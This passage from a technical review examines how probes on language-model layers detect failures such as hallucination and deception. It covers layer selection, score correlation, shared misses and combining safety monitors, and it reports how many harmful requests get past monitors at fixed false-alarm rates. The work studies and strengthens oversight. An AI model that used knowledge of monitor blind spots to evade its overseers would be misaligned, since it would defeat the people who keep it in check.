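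They compared the resulting sets by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of layers two sets share divided by the number of distinct layers across both. The average was 0.119 for the 8B model and 0.133 for the 4B model. For comparison, two sets of four with one layer in common have a similarity of 0.14, and random sets of four from 36 layers would average about 0.07. Layer rankings were also uncorrelated between runs. Yet the probes performed almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.871 ± 0.004 and 0.866 ± 0.003.

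### Why near-equal choices do not prove redundancy

If many different sets of layers predict the same event equally well, the same information may be present at many depths. This is plausible because the residual stream carries what earlier layers add forward to later ones. Fu and colleagues give this account but call it only "one plausible explanation", and other explanations also fit the result.

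Equally accurate probes can also miss different failures, like the invented probes A and C in the first section. Selecting by accuracy alone gives no basis for preferring either, so the choice will vary with the sample, just as it would between redundant probes. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the probes' scores and misses on the same examples.

The size of the sets also matters, because four layers scattered over a 36-layer network will often include at least one from each broad region. If the signal is readable in only one region, many sets of four can include a layer that carries it, even though most single layers do not. Fu and colleagues' single-layer results are consistent with this. They scored probes by the proportion of tokens saved, with a heavy penalty for lost accuracy. On the 8B model, the best single-layer probe scored 0.100 and the worst scored −0.162, so the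 worst probe's accuracy penalty outweighed its token savings. The gap was smaller on the 4B model, where the best scored 0.075 and the worst 0.024.

The training method may also have made the ten probes more alike. The selector learned partly by imitating the predictions of the large probe on all layers, so every run had the same target and the same data. Near-zero correlations between the rankings could mean that the selector hardly learned to tell layers apart. Fu and colleagues made the final choice of layers by counting votes over the ten runs. But on the 8B model, this choice scored higher than the average of ten random sets (0.213 against 0.166). On the 4B model, it scored about the same as four evenly spaced layers (0.175 against 0.176).

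### The inflation from reporting the best layer

A developer who measures 32 probes on a test set and reports the highest accuracy will tend to overstate it. Every measurement contains some luck, and the highest one has probably had more than its share. Suppose that all $L$ layers have the same true accuracy $a$, and that each measured accuracy $\hat a_\ell$ has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $r$ with the error at any other layer. The expected inflation is then

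$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_\ell \hat a_\ell\bigr]-a = c_L\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r},$$

where $c_L$ is the expected maximum of $L$ independent standard normal variables, about 2.07 for 32 layers. With 200 test examples and a true accuracy of 50%, $\sigma$ is 3.5 percentage points. The inflation is about 7 points if the errors are independent and about 2 points if their correlation is 0.9. When probes at different layers make the same mistakes, searching over them gives luck less room.

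The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and report its accuracy on another. Ravulapalli and colleagues do this with their three-way split. Nested cross-validation also does this but wastes less data. It sets aside one part of the data, chooses the layer by cross-validation within the rest, and tests that choice on the part set aside, then repeats the process for every other part. The chosen layer may differ from one repeat to the next, so the result measures how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer.

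Acharya and colleagues measured how much picking the best layer after the fact inflates accuracy in their spelling experiments. They divided about 800 examples per task into three parts and trained probes at 12 layers of each model. They scored each part at the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. Taking the peak over all layers instead gave accuracies 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task. The inflation did not increase with the number of layers in the model, although every model had the same 12 candidate depths.

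Their selection was held out but not fully nested. With the data split into parts A, B and C, they chose the layer to test on A by comparing accuracies on B and C. But the probe they tested on B had been trained on A and C, so the labels in A had some influence on the choice. They measured the inflation against this partly protected baseline, so the full effect could be somewhat larger. It could also be larger in studies with fewer examples or more candidate layers.

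An inflation of 0.01 or 0.02 hardly affects the conclusion that a signal is present. It matters more when two methods differ by a similar amount, for instance when comparing the best layer, picked on the test set, with the depth mean, which requires no choice of layer. The AUROC of 0.760 that Mishra and colleagues report at layer 18 is also the highest in a sweep over all layers. They did test a frozen probe from layer 16 on 15 problem families that they wrote after training it. Its AUROC was 0.820 overall but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail, and 15 families are too few for a precise estimate.

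### Peaks that reflect only the wording

A separate test set does not help if the probe has learned the wrong thing. At layer 0 the state at each position is just the embedding of one token, before any other part of the text has had an effect on it. If a probe reads the average over a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, with embeddings $e(x_t)$, its score is

$$w^\top\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e(x_t)\Bigr)+b=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w^\top e(x_t)+b.$$

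Each token adds a fixed amount to the probe's score, regardless of its position or context. This makes the probe a bag-of-words classifier, whose output depends only on which words occur in a text and how often.

When Karne and Balaji searched every layer of their two robot models, the best-scoring layers were near the input in both, including layer 0 for four of the five tasks in OpenVLA-OFT. The AUROC there was between 0.96 and 1.00, but a bag-of-words classifier did equally well, so the harmful and harmless instructions evidently differed in vocabulary. The depth profile alone would have suggested that these models represent harmful intent best before doing any computation.

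Karne and Balaji therefore excluded the first quarter of the layers in every model, and fixed this rule before they saw any results under it. With those layers excluded, the AUROC for instructions that stated the harm as a fact was 0.80 in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.83 in π0.5. Wording is easiest to read in the excluded layers, but later layers still carry information about it, so a probe at layer 20 may rely on it too.

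Comparing the probes directly with the prompt's wording is more informative. In Mishra and colleagues' study, a classifier given only the prompt's words had an AUROC of 0.651, well below the best probe's 0.760. As a stricter control, *From Behavior to Mechanism* trains the same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that never produced the unusual responses. That probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, which shows how much of the result comes from the prompts themselves. The remaining 14 points or so in the large model's result are better evidence of something specific to that model, though a larger model may also simply encode the same prompt in more detail.

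An early peak can be a real result. Word identity is a property of the token, so Li and Subramani had good reason to expect it in the first layers. Acharya and colleagues found that about 70% of the spelling information that probes could recover from a word's own tokens was already in the embedding. The same peak would be suspicious in a deception detector, which should depend on more than word choice.

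### Dips caused by normalisation

The last point of a depth profile can be misleading for a different reason. Many researchers extract states with the Hugging Face library, and Acharya and colleagues note that the last state it returns for a decoder model has already passed through the final normalisation. A profile drawn from this output therefore compares raw states from earlier layers with one normalised state.

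This can lower a probe's accuracy at the last layer in two ways. First, most probes are trained with a penalty on the sum of their squared weights. If normalisation makes every coordinate ten times smaller, a probe needs weights ten times larger to produce the same scores, which makes the penalty a hundred times larger. Rescaling each coordinate to the same spread before training fixes this problem. Second, normalisation divides each text's state by that state's overall size, which erases any signal in the size. For example, the states $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$ become identical, and no later rescaling can separate them.

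Acharya and colleagues did not see such a dip in their probes. They noticed the problem because an early version of their code normalised the last state a second time before computing the model's answers. This error changed the answer in a median of 7% of examples. A developer who sees a sudden drop at the last layer can check for the artefact by extracting the state before the final normalisation, or by applying the same normalisation at every layer.

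### Why three layers in a row is weak evidence

Some studies measure where a signal first becomes readable instead of where it is strongest. A common rule is to pick the first layer at which probe accuracy exceeds a chance threshold and stays above it for three layers in a row. If the layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck, the chance that three given layers would all exceed it would be 1 in 8,000.

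Neighbouring layers hold nearly the same state, so their scores are far from independent. If chance scores are normally distributed and those of neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.9, a layer next to one that has crossed the threshold will also cross it about 64% of the time. A second or third crossing among neighbouring layers therefore adds little evidence.

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested the three-layer rule on synthetic data with 65 stages, where they knew the stage at which the signal began. A strong signal caused no difficulty. For a weak signal that began at stage 20, the rule gave stage 22 when the noise was independent between stages. When the noise had a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring stages, the rule gave stage 1, which is 19 stages too early. A rule that required five layers in a row gave stage 20.

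The five-layer rule correctly estimated the onset of the weak signal, but the estimate was unstable. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled the synthetic data, the estimated onset ranged from stage 0 to stage 22, so the data could hardly rule out a signal that was present from the start.

They then measured false alarms on real states from Boltz-1, which is a protein structure model rather than a language model. The probes had to identify where on a protein other molecules can bind. To test each rule without a signal, the team shuffled the labels within each protein and refitted the probes at all 48 layers, using the same shuffle at every layer to preserve the correlation between layers. Across 100 shuffles, the three-layer rule gave a false onset in 12% to 17% of cases and the five-layer rule in 4% to 7%, against a target of 5%. Requiring only one layer above the threshold gave a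 false onset about 70% of the time.

With the true labels, the probes exceeded the threshold at every layer, so the onset was the first layer for all four groups of proteins and could not distinguish them. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had planned a second measure for this case, the earliest layer to reach 90% of the total improvement over the first layer. With their main set of features, this layer was between 14 and 22, depending on the group. The measure depends on the height of the peak, so chance can affect it just as it can affect the choice of a best layer.

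The number of layers that keeps false alarms near 5% depends on how strongly a model's layers are correlated, so five is not a universal standard. Language models may differ from Boltz-1 in how correlated their layers are. A researcher can find the right number for a given model by repeating the shuffling procedure on it.

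## How much the scores of different layers share

When two layers' probes are both good, the correlation between their scores over a test set is a misleading measure of how much they share. Both probes give failures high scores and non-failures low scores, so the scores correlate even if the probes have nothing else in common.

### Correlation within each class

The size of this effect depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the scores, which is the gap between the average failure and the average non-failure divided by the standard deviation within a class. Suppose that half the examples are failures, that two layers have the same SNR $\Delta$, and that their scores have a correlation of $r$ within each class. Over the whole test set, the correlation is then

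$$r_{\text{all}}=\frac{r+\Delta^2/4}{1+\Delta^2/4}.$$

The class means lie half a gap above and below the overall mean, so the label adds $\Delta^2/4$, in units of the within-class variance, to the variance of each score and to their covariance.

In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at every layer of six models to tell false statements from true ones. In Llama-2-7B, the layer that did best on the training data had an SNR of 1.11 on HaluEval2 and 2.33 on TrueFalse, two collections of labelled statements. If two layers both had these SNRs and their scores were uncorrelated within each class, the scores would still have an overall correlation of 0.23 on HaluEval2 and 0.58 on TrueFalse. The layers would seem to overlap much more on TrueFalse, although the only difference is that the probes are more accurate there.

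To remove the effect of the label, a developer subtracts from each score the average score of its class at that layer and correlates what remains. If $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariance matrices of the layer scores among failures and non-failures, the within-class correlation between layers $j$ and $k$ is

$$R_{jk}=\frac{\Sigma_{jk}}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{jj}\Sigma_{kk}}},\qquad \Sigma=\tfrac12(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1).$$

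The scores should come from examples not used to train the probes, because overfitting distorts the spread within each class. Averaging the correlation over the two classes can also hide a difference between them. Only the correlation among failures is relevant to whether two monitors miss the same failures.

### Effective rank

With 32 layers, the matrix $R$ holds 496 different correlations. The effective rank condenses them into one number. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ be the eigenvalues of $R$, which measure how much the scores vary along $m$ perpendicular directions and add up to $m$. Then

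$$\mathrm{erank}(R)=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{k=1}^{m}p_k\ln p_k\Bigr),\qquad p_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{m}.$$

The effective rank is $m$ if the scores are uncorrelated and 1 if all correlations are 1. With 32 layers and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, it is 7.4.

Guo and colleagues computed this quantity for the attention heads within a layer, the parallel units that make up its attention part. They trained a separate probe on each head. The average correlation was 0.75 and the effective rank was 3.5 for the 28 heads of a layer in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.65 and 5.7 for the 32 heads of a layer in Llama-2-7B. These are ordinary correlations between the probes' predicted probabilities, so part of the overlap arises because the probes all predict the same label. They also compare heads within a layer, so they don't measure how much different layers share.

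*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses effective rank differently, to measure a model's uncertainty. It computes the effective rank of a matrix of internal states from several layers and several sampled answers. This value does not measure how much the scores of different probes repeat one another.

### A shared offset and layer-specific noise

A simple model shows how correlation limits the benefit of combining layers. For example $i$ with class $c$, Guo and colleagues write the score at layer $\ell$ as

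$$s_{i\ell}=\mu_{\ell c}+\alpha_i+\xi_{i\ell}.$$

Here $\mu_{\ell c}$ is the class mean at that layer, $\alpha_i$ is an offset that shifts the example's scores equally at all layers, and $\xi_{i\ell}$ is layer-specific noise. This is a random-intercept model. For instance, a false statement that resembles true ones at every layer has a negative offset, and the probes tend to miss it at all layers.

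The simplest version gives the offset a variance of $\sigma_\alpha^2$ and the noise a variance of $\sigma_\xi^2$ at every layer, and assumes that the offset and all the noise terms are independent. The scores at any two layers then have the same within-class correlation,

$$r=\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\xi^2},$$

which is also the fraction of the within-class variance that the layers share.

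Now take the depth mean, the equally weighted average of all $m$ layer scores. The offset is the same in every score, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The noise terms add up to a variance of $m\sigma_\xi^2$, and dividing the sum by $m$ divides this by $m^2$. The variance of the depth mean within a class is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s_i\mid c)=\sigma_\alpha^2+\frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{m}.$$

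If all layers have the same gap between the classes, the depth mean has that gap too. Its SNR exceeds that of a single layer by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\xi^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\xi^2/m}}=\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}}.$$

As the number of layers grows, this factor approaches a ceiling of $1/\sqrt r$.

| Within-class correlation | 2 layers | 8 layers | 32 layers | Ceiling |
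|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 5.66 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.61 | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

At a correlation of 0.6, eight layers provide most of the possible gain. When the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(\mathrm{SNR}/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A layer with an SNR of 1.2 therefore has an AUROC of 0.80. Averaging eight such layers would raise it to 0.85, and averaging 32 would raise it to 0.86, where it would stay even with more layers.

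Averaging the scores of all 32 layers works as well as averaging 1.6 independent layers would ($1.28^2 \approx 1.6$), even though the effective rank of the scores is 7.4. Effective rank is therefore a poor predictor of the gain from averaging. It includes many directions in which the scores vary little, and it doesn't depend on which directions separate the classes.

### How much real layers share

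The shared fraction follows from a quantity that Guo and colleagues report for each model and dataset. Their "offset penalty" is

$$\gamma=\sqrt{1+\frac{m\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}},$$

the factor by which the shared offset increases the standard deviation of the depth mean. Solving for the shared fraction gives

$$r=\frac{\gamma^2-1}{\gamma^2-1+m}.$$

For Llama-2-7B on HaluEval2, $\gamma$ is 7.02 and $m$ is 32, so the shared fraction is $48.3/80.3$, or about 0.60. The table shows the same calculation for all 18 conditions. HELM is a third collection of labelled statements.

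| Model | Layers | HaluEval2 | HELM | TrueFalse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The offset penalties range from 4.4 to 8.7, but the penalty grows with the number of layers, so the largest penalty doesn't imply the largest overlap. Qwen2.5-32B has the largest penalty, 8.7 on HaluEval2, but a shared fraction of only 0.54. In every model, the layers share most on HaluEval2 and least on TrueFalse, the reverse of what we would expect if the label inflated the correlations. The corresponding ceilings on averaging range from 1.25 to 1.64.

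These fractions were estimated by assuming that the noise at different layers is independent, which the data contradict. Guo and colleagues also computed the slope of each example's scores against depth. The shared offset cancels out of the slope, so under the simple model the only noise left in it would be independent noise. For Llama-2-7B on HaluEval2, the model predicts that the slope's SNR is 1.01 times that of the depth mean, but the measured ratio was 0.51. The predicted ratio is too high in all 18 conditions, by a factor of 1.5 to 3.4. The noise evidently drifts gradually with depth, so neighbouring layers tend to err in the same direction.

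Even where the model fails, the formula for the gain holds for layers with equal variances and equal gaps, whatever the pattern of correlations, if $r$ is the average over all pairs. But different sets of eight layers may no longer be equally good. Neighbouring layers will have a correlation above the average, so averaging them should help less than averaging layers spread over the network.

A separate experiment is consistent with a very high correlation between neighbouring layers' scores. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained hallucination probes on three models and three datasets. They used cross-validation to select the five best layers, which were usually consecutive, and averaged the five probes' predictions. The averaged prediction beat the best single layer in all nine conditions, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086 in AUROC, with a mean of 0.954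 against 0.952 for the best layer. If the five layers were equally good and their scores normally distributed, a gain this small would imply a within-class correlation of about 0.97. The true value may be somewhat lower, because the other four layers were probably a little weaker than the best layer used for comparison.

Unequal layers also reduce the gain from averaging in Guo and colleagues' data. For Llama-2-7B on HaluEval2, the depth mean had an SNR 1.13 times that of the single layer chosen on the training data, whereas the formula gives 1.28. An average class gap 12% smaller than the chosen layer's would account for the difference. Averaging in weak layers can even give a worse result than using the best single layer, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the average over all layers reached an AUROC of only 0.944.

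Guo and colleagues' probes read the output of one attention head per layer, not the residual stream. The stream carries forward content from earlier layers, so probes that read it may share more than these estimates suggest. The estimates also describe the full sample and include no measure of uncertainty.

Some developers use the similarity of internal states as a substitute for score correlation. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) describes a hallucination detector that picks several layers one at a time and penalises candidates that resemble those already chosen, because ranking by quality alone tends to select neighbouring layers. The penalty compares average directions in the internal states. Two layers with different directions can still produce the same scores, so penalising within-class score correlation would address redundancy more directly.

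### What one layer adds to another

Correlation describes how two scores vary together, but a developer who already monitors layer 20 wants to know whether adding layer 40 would improve detection. The developer can't tell this from the difference in the two probes' accuracy, because a weaker probe at layer 40 may still catch failures that the layer 20 probe misses.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what a new state $h_k$ adds to a baseline state $h_j$. The method trains one probe on $h_j$ alone and another on $h_j$ joined to $h_k$, then measures how much the second probe improves on the first. This measure does not increase when $h_k$ repeats information in $h_j$, or decrease when $h_k$ lacks information that $h_j$ already supplies.

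The method estimates usable information, which depends on the kind of probe allowed. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of probes, for example all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$ after reading a state $h$ is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log f[h](Y)\bigr],$$

where $f[h](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label. This is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family can reach. The usable information that layer $k$ adds to layer $j$ is then

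$$I_{\mathcal V}(h_k\to Y\mid h_j)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h_j)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h_j,h_k).$$

The restriction to a family of probes is essential because adding a later layer would not improve an unlimited readout of all the states at one layer.

Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo and RoBERTa, two older language models, with the word embeddings as the baseline. When they simply subtracted the baseline's score from each layer's, part-of-speech information appeared to fall from 0.20 bits in ELMo's first layer to 0.16 in its second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits. In RoBERTa, too, part-of-speech information from context remained in deeper layers, while the information already in the embeddings declined. For names and sentiment, conditioning on the embeddings made no difference.

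The same procedure would work with layer 20 as the baseline and model failure as the label. But joining two layers' states doubles the number of weights, and with few labelled failures the larger probe can overfit and appear to gain nothing from the second layer. A simpler version fits a logistic regression to the two layers' scores, which needs only two weights and an intercept. It measures what one trained probe adds to another, but would miss any information that only a probe trained on both states together could use.

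The size of a conditional gain also depends on the dataset. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires working out how much the studies' true effects vary. Garg then probed the models for the combined precision of the studies, using the studies' reported sampling variances as the baseline. On data where those variances mattered more, the conditional gain in explained variance fell from 0.58 to 0.31. This drop does not show that the models' states had become less informative, because the largest gain that the data allowed also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the models still recovered about 95% of it.

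A second layer may add less on a new dataset because the first already detects nearly every failure, or because the failures are harder to detect at any depth. Garg generated his own data, so he could calculate the largest possible gain exactly. For real deception, nobody knows the largest possible gain, and underestimating it overstates the share of it that the second layer recovers.

Few studies of hallucinations and related failures yet condition on another layer. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) computes usable information at each layer separately. So does *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025), which uses the logit lens to measure how well each layer supports answers based on the prompt. These separate measurements do not show how much information the layers provide together.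 Two layers that each supply 0.3 bits could jointly supply anywhere from 0.3 bits to more than 0.6.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The last possibility is that two readouts are informative only in combination. Suppose an early readout shows whether a statement is true, and a late one shows whether the model is about to affirm it. The model gives a false answer whenever the two differ. If half the statements are true and the model affirms half of them regardless of their truth, neither readout alone predicts false answers better than chance, but together they identify every one. The depth mean would not help, because no weighted sum of the two readouts ranks false answers above correct ones better than chance.

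Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, call this part of the information synergistic. They divide everything that two sources $S_1$ and $S_2$ reveal about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(Y;S_1,S_2)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Unq}_1+\mathrm{Unq}_2+\mathrm{Syn},$$

$$I(Y;S_1)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Unq}_1,\qquad I(Y;S_2)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Unq}_2.$$

The mutual information $I$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the target, in bits. The redundant part is available from either source, each unique part from one source only, and the synergistic part only from both together. The second source adds its unique part and the synergistic part to the information from the first. Researchers call this scheme partial information decomposition.

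The three equations contain four unknown parts, so one part needs a separate definition. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each outcome of the target, the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, and then averaging over the outcomes. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) objects that this does not fully capture the idea of shared information. If the sources are two independent coin flips and the target is the pair of results, each flip provides one bit about the target, so the definition counts one bit as redundant, although neither flip reveals anything about the other. A later definition by Bertschinger and colleagues starts from unique information instead, and *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) adopts it.

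Both definitions have an awkward consequence for monitors, which the invented probes from the first section illustrate. Probes A, B and C are each right on eight of the ten examples. A and B make the same errors, while A and C share none. With equal numbers of failures and non-failures, each probe alone provides 0.28 bits about the label. A and C agree on six of the ten examples and are always right when they agree. Their scores provide no information about the label on the four where they disagree, so together they provide 0.6 bits.

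| Pair | Redundant | Unique to either | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| A and C | 0.28 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The redundancy is 0.28 bits for both pairs, even though one pair has identical errors and the other has none in common. Only the synergy differs, because both definitions calculate redundancy from each source's separate relation to the target, regardless of how the sources' errors coincide.

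Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, proves a similar result for sources and a target with a joint normal distribution. Under a class of definitions of redundancy, it equals the smaller of the two sources' separate contributions, however correlated the sources are, so the weaker source has no unique information. His target is continuous, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a yes-or-no label. But it suggests that the gain from averaging out noise across two equally good layers would count as synergy in this scheme, not as unique information.

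Barrett also shows that a source with no relation to the target can be useful. Suppose one layer separates the classes and another does not, but their scores have a within-class correlation of 0.6. The second score then measures part of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.6 times the second score from the first raises the SNR by 25%, whereas averaging the two scores lowers it by 44%. For comparison, averaging two equally good layers with the same correlation raises the SNR by 12%. A layer with an AUROC of 0.5 can therefore be worth keeping if a developer can estimate the weights reliably.

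### Applications to language-model layers

Most published decompositions of language models don't address failure detection. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports measurements on pairs of attention heads while the models processed prompts from six categories of cognitive task. Interactions were most synergistic in the middle layers and mostly redundant in the early and late layers. The analysis concerns information that persists in the heads' activity over time, so it doesn't show that probes in the middle layers complement one another in detecting lies.

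*Skip-It?* (2025) uses the decomposition to describe when a layer in a vision-language model is redundant. The target is the layer's own state, and the layer is redundant if that state contains little information that the previous state lacks. The overlap is again between internal states, not between readouts of a failure.

The restriction to pairs is practical, because a full decomposition over all the units of a model is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains. Two sources give four parts, but three give 18 and four give 166. There is also a theoretical obstacle, because *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three or more sources, no decomposition can satisfy all the usual axioms and keep every part non-negative. In conditional probing, however, the baseline can contain the scores of any number of layers,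 and testing one more layer still requires only two fits.

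## Whether readouts at different depths miss the same cases

The information measures in the previous section gave the same redundancy for two probes with identical errors as for two probes with no errors in common, so a developer who wants to know whether two monitors miss the same failures has to count the misses directly. The count requires a threshold for each monitor and a held-out set of model failures on which both have run. Each failure is then caught by both monitors, only the first, only the second, or neither.

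| | Monitor B catches | Monitor B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor A catches** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Monitor A misses** | $c$ | $d$ |

The letters are shares of all failures, so they add up to 1. Monitor A misses a share $p_A=c+d$, and monitor B misses a share $p_B=b+d$.

### Measures of shared misses

The simplest measure is the joint miss rate, $d$, which is the share of model failures that both monitors miss. Researchers who combine classifiers call it the double-fault rate, although they usually also count false alarms that both classifiers raise.

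The double-fault rate depends on the quality of the monitors as well as on their overlap. Monitors with independent misses would both miss a share $p_Ap_B$, which is 4% if each misses 20% and 25% if each misses half. Two other measures take this into account. One is the Q statistic, which Kuncheva and Whitaker included in their 2003 comparison of diversity measures for classifiers:

$$Q=\frac{ad-bc}{ad+bc}.$$

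Q is 0 for independent misses and $-1$ if the monitors catch some failures together but miss none together. The other measure is Cohen's kappa, which the first section applied to misses and false alarms at once. For misses alone it becomes

$$\kappa=\frac{2(d-p_Ap_B)}{p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)}.$$

The table compares four invented pairs of monitors. The next subsection explains its last column.

| Pair | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Q | Kappa | Effective number |
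|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical misses | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly shared misses | 20% | 20% | 15% | 0.96 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Independent misses | 20% | 20% | 4% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B's misses all among A's | 40% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.29 | 1.43 |

In the last pair, B catches every failure that A catches, so Q is 1. Kappa is only 0.29 because A misses many failures that B catches. Monitors at different depths often differ in quality, so a developer who looks only at kappa could mistake a useless second monitor for a complementary one.

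### The effective number of independent monitors

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts the joint miss rate into a number of monitors. The "layers" in the title are layers of defence around an AI agent, not layers of a transformer. They consist of a rule filter and several language models that judge each action the agent proposes. The formula works for any set of monitors, though. Let $g$ be the geometric mean of their miss rates and $P$ their joint miss rate. If $n$ independent monitors each missed a share $g$, they would all miss a share $g^n$. Setting this equal to $P$ and solving for $n$ gives

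$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

If two monitors each miss 20% of failures and both miss the same 4%, as independent monitors would, their effective number is 2. If they both miss the same 15%, the effective number is $\ln 0.15/\ln 0.20=1.18$, so the second monitor adds less than a fifth of what an independent one would add to the effective number.

The effective number can be as low as 1 only when all the monitors have the same miss rate. The joint miss rate cannot exceed that of the best monitor, so the effective number is at least $\ln(\min p)/\ln g$. For the last pair in the table, this minimum is 1.43, which is also the observed value. A developer who didn't know the minimum might read 1.43 as partial independence.

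The estimate also needs many failures. With 100 failures and 4 joint misses, the exact 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. If each readout misses 20% of failures, the effective number could be between 1.4 and 2.8.

Yang measured these quantities on 560 agent actions that the defences should have blocked. Two of the language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, which gives an effective number of 1.32. The rule filter missed 13.4%, but it and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, which gives an effective number of 2.06. The effective number was between 1.2 and 1.6 for all six pairs of judges, and between 1.8 and 2.1 for all four pairs of the rule filter and a judge. The contrast was weaker on another team's collection of risky code, where the pairs with the rule filter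 were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Two probes on the same residual stream are probably more like two judges than like a judge and a rule filter, because they read states that share most of their content and developers usually train them on the same examples. But we can't use this analogy to estimate how often probes at different layers of a transformer miss the same cases.

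Yang also found that extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule filter's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but any combination of the filter with three judges still missed exactly the same actions as before. At least one judge in each combination already caught the additional actions the filter caught. Similarly, a better probe at layer 20 may add nothing to a system that also reads layer 40.

### Any-alarm and all-alarm rules

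An any-alarm rule raises the alarm if at least one monitor does. It misses a failure only when every monitor misses it, so shared misses limit its benefit. An all-alarm rule raises the alarm only if every monitor does, so it misses every failure that any monitor misses. If two monitors each miss 20% of failures and both miss the same 15%, the any-alarm rule misses 15% and the all-alarm rule misses 25%. If their misses were independent, the figures would be 4% and 36%.

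False alarms accumulate under the any-alarm rule, as the first section showed. Eight monitors with a false-positive rate of 1% each reach 8% together if no two of them flag the same harmless text. Under the all-alarm rule, the combined rate can't exceed 1%. Comparing eight monitors under the any-alarm rule with a single monitor at 1% would credit the eight with catches that the single monitor could also have made at a lower threshold. A fair comparison sets the same total false-positive rate for both and adjusts the thresholds to meet it.

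The adjustment can make each monitor miss many more failures. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the average failure scores three standard deviations above the average non-failure. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% then misses 25% of failures. To guarantee that eight monitors have a combined false-positive rate of at most 1%, however much their false alarms overlap, each must be set to a rate of 0.125%, at which it misses 51% of failures. If the misses were independent, fewer than 1% of failures would escape all eight. But if the monitors missed the same failures and still raised different false alarms, the combination would miss 51%, about twice as many as one monitor alone at 1%.

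In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) made this comparison on real monitors. Karne took 647 harmful requests and used a language model to produce a set with an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Gemma-4-31B-IT refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. The table shows how many of these 344 got past pairs of monitors that read the model's internal states. The linear probe reads layer 31. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reads layer 28. Latent Guard compares the state with average harmful and harmless states over layers 26 to 28 and 36 to 40. Used alone at a false-positive rate of 1%, the three monitors missed 270, 259 and 261 requests, respectively.

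| Pair | Any alarm, each monitor at 1% | Any alarm, total at 1% | Averaged ranks, total at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and attention probes | 231 | 276 | 232 |
| Linear probe and Latent Guard | 231 | 261 | 241 |
| Attention probe and Latent Guard | 223 | 250 | 243 |

When each monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, every pair seems to improve on its members, but the pair's total false-positive rate is then 1.6%. With the total held at 1%, the two probes together let through 276 requests, more than either one alone. At the same total rate, the any-alarm rule over all seven of Karne's monitors let through 184 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. Four of the seven monitors read only the text.

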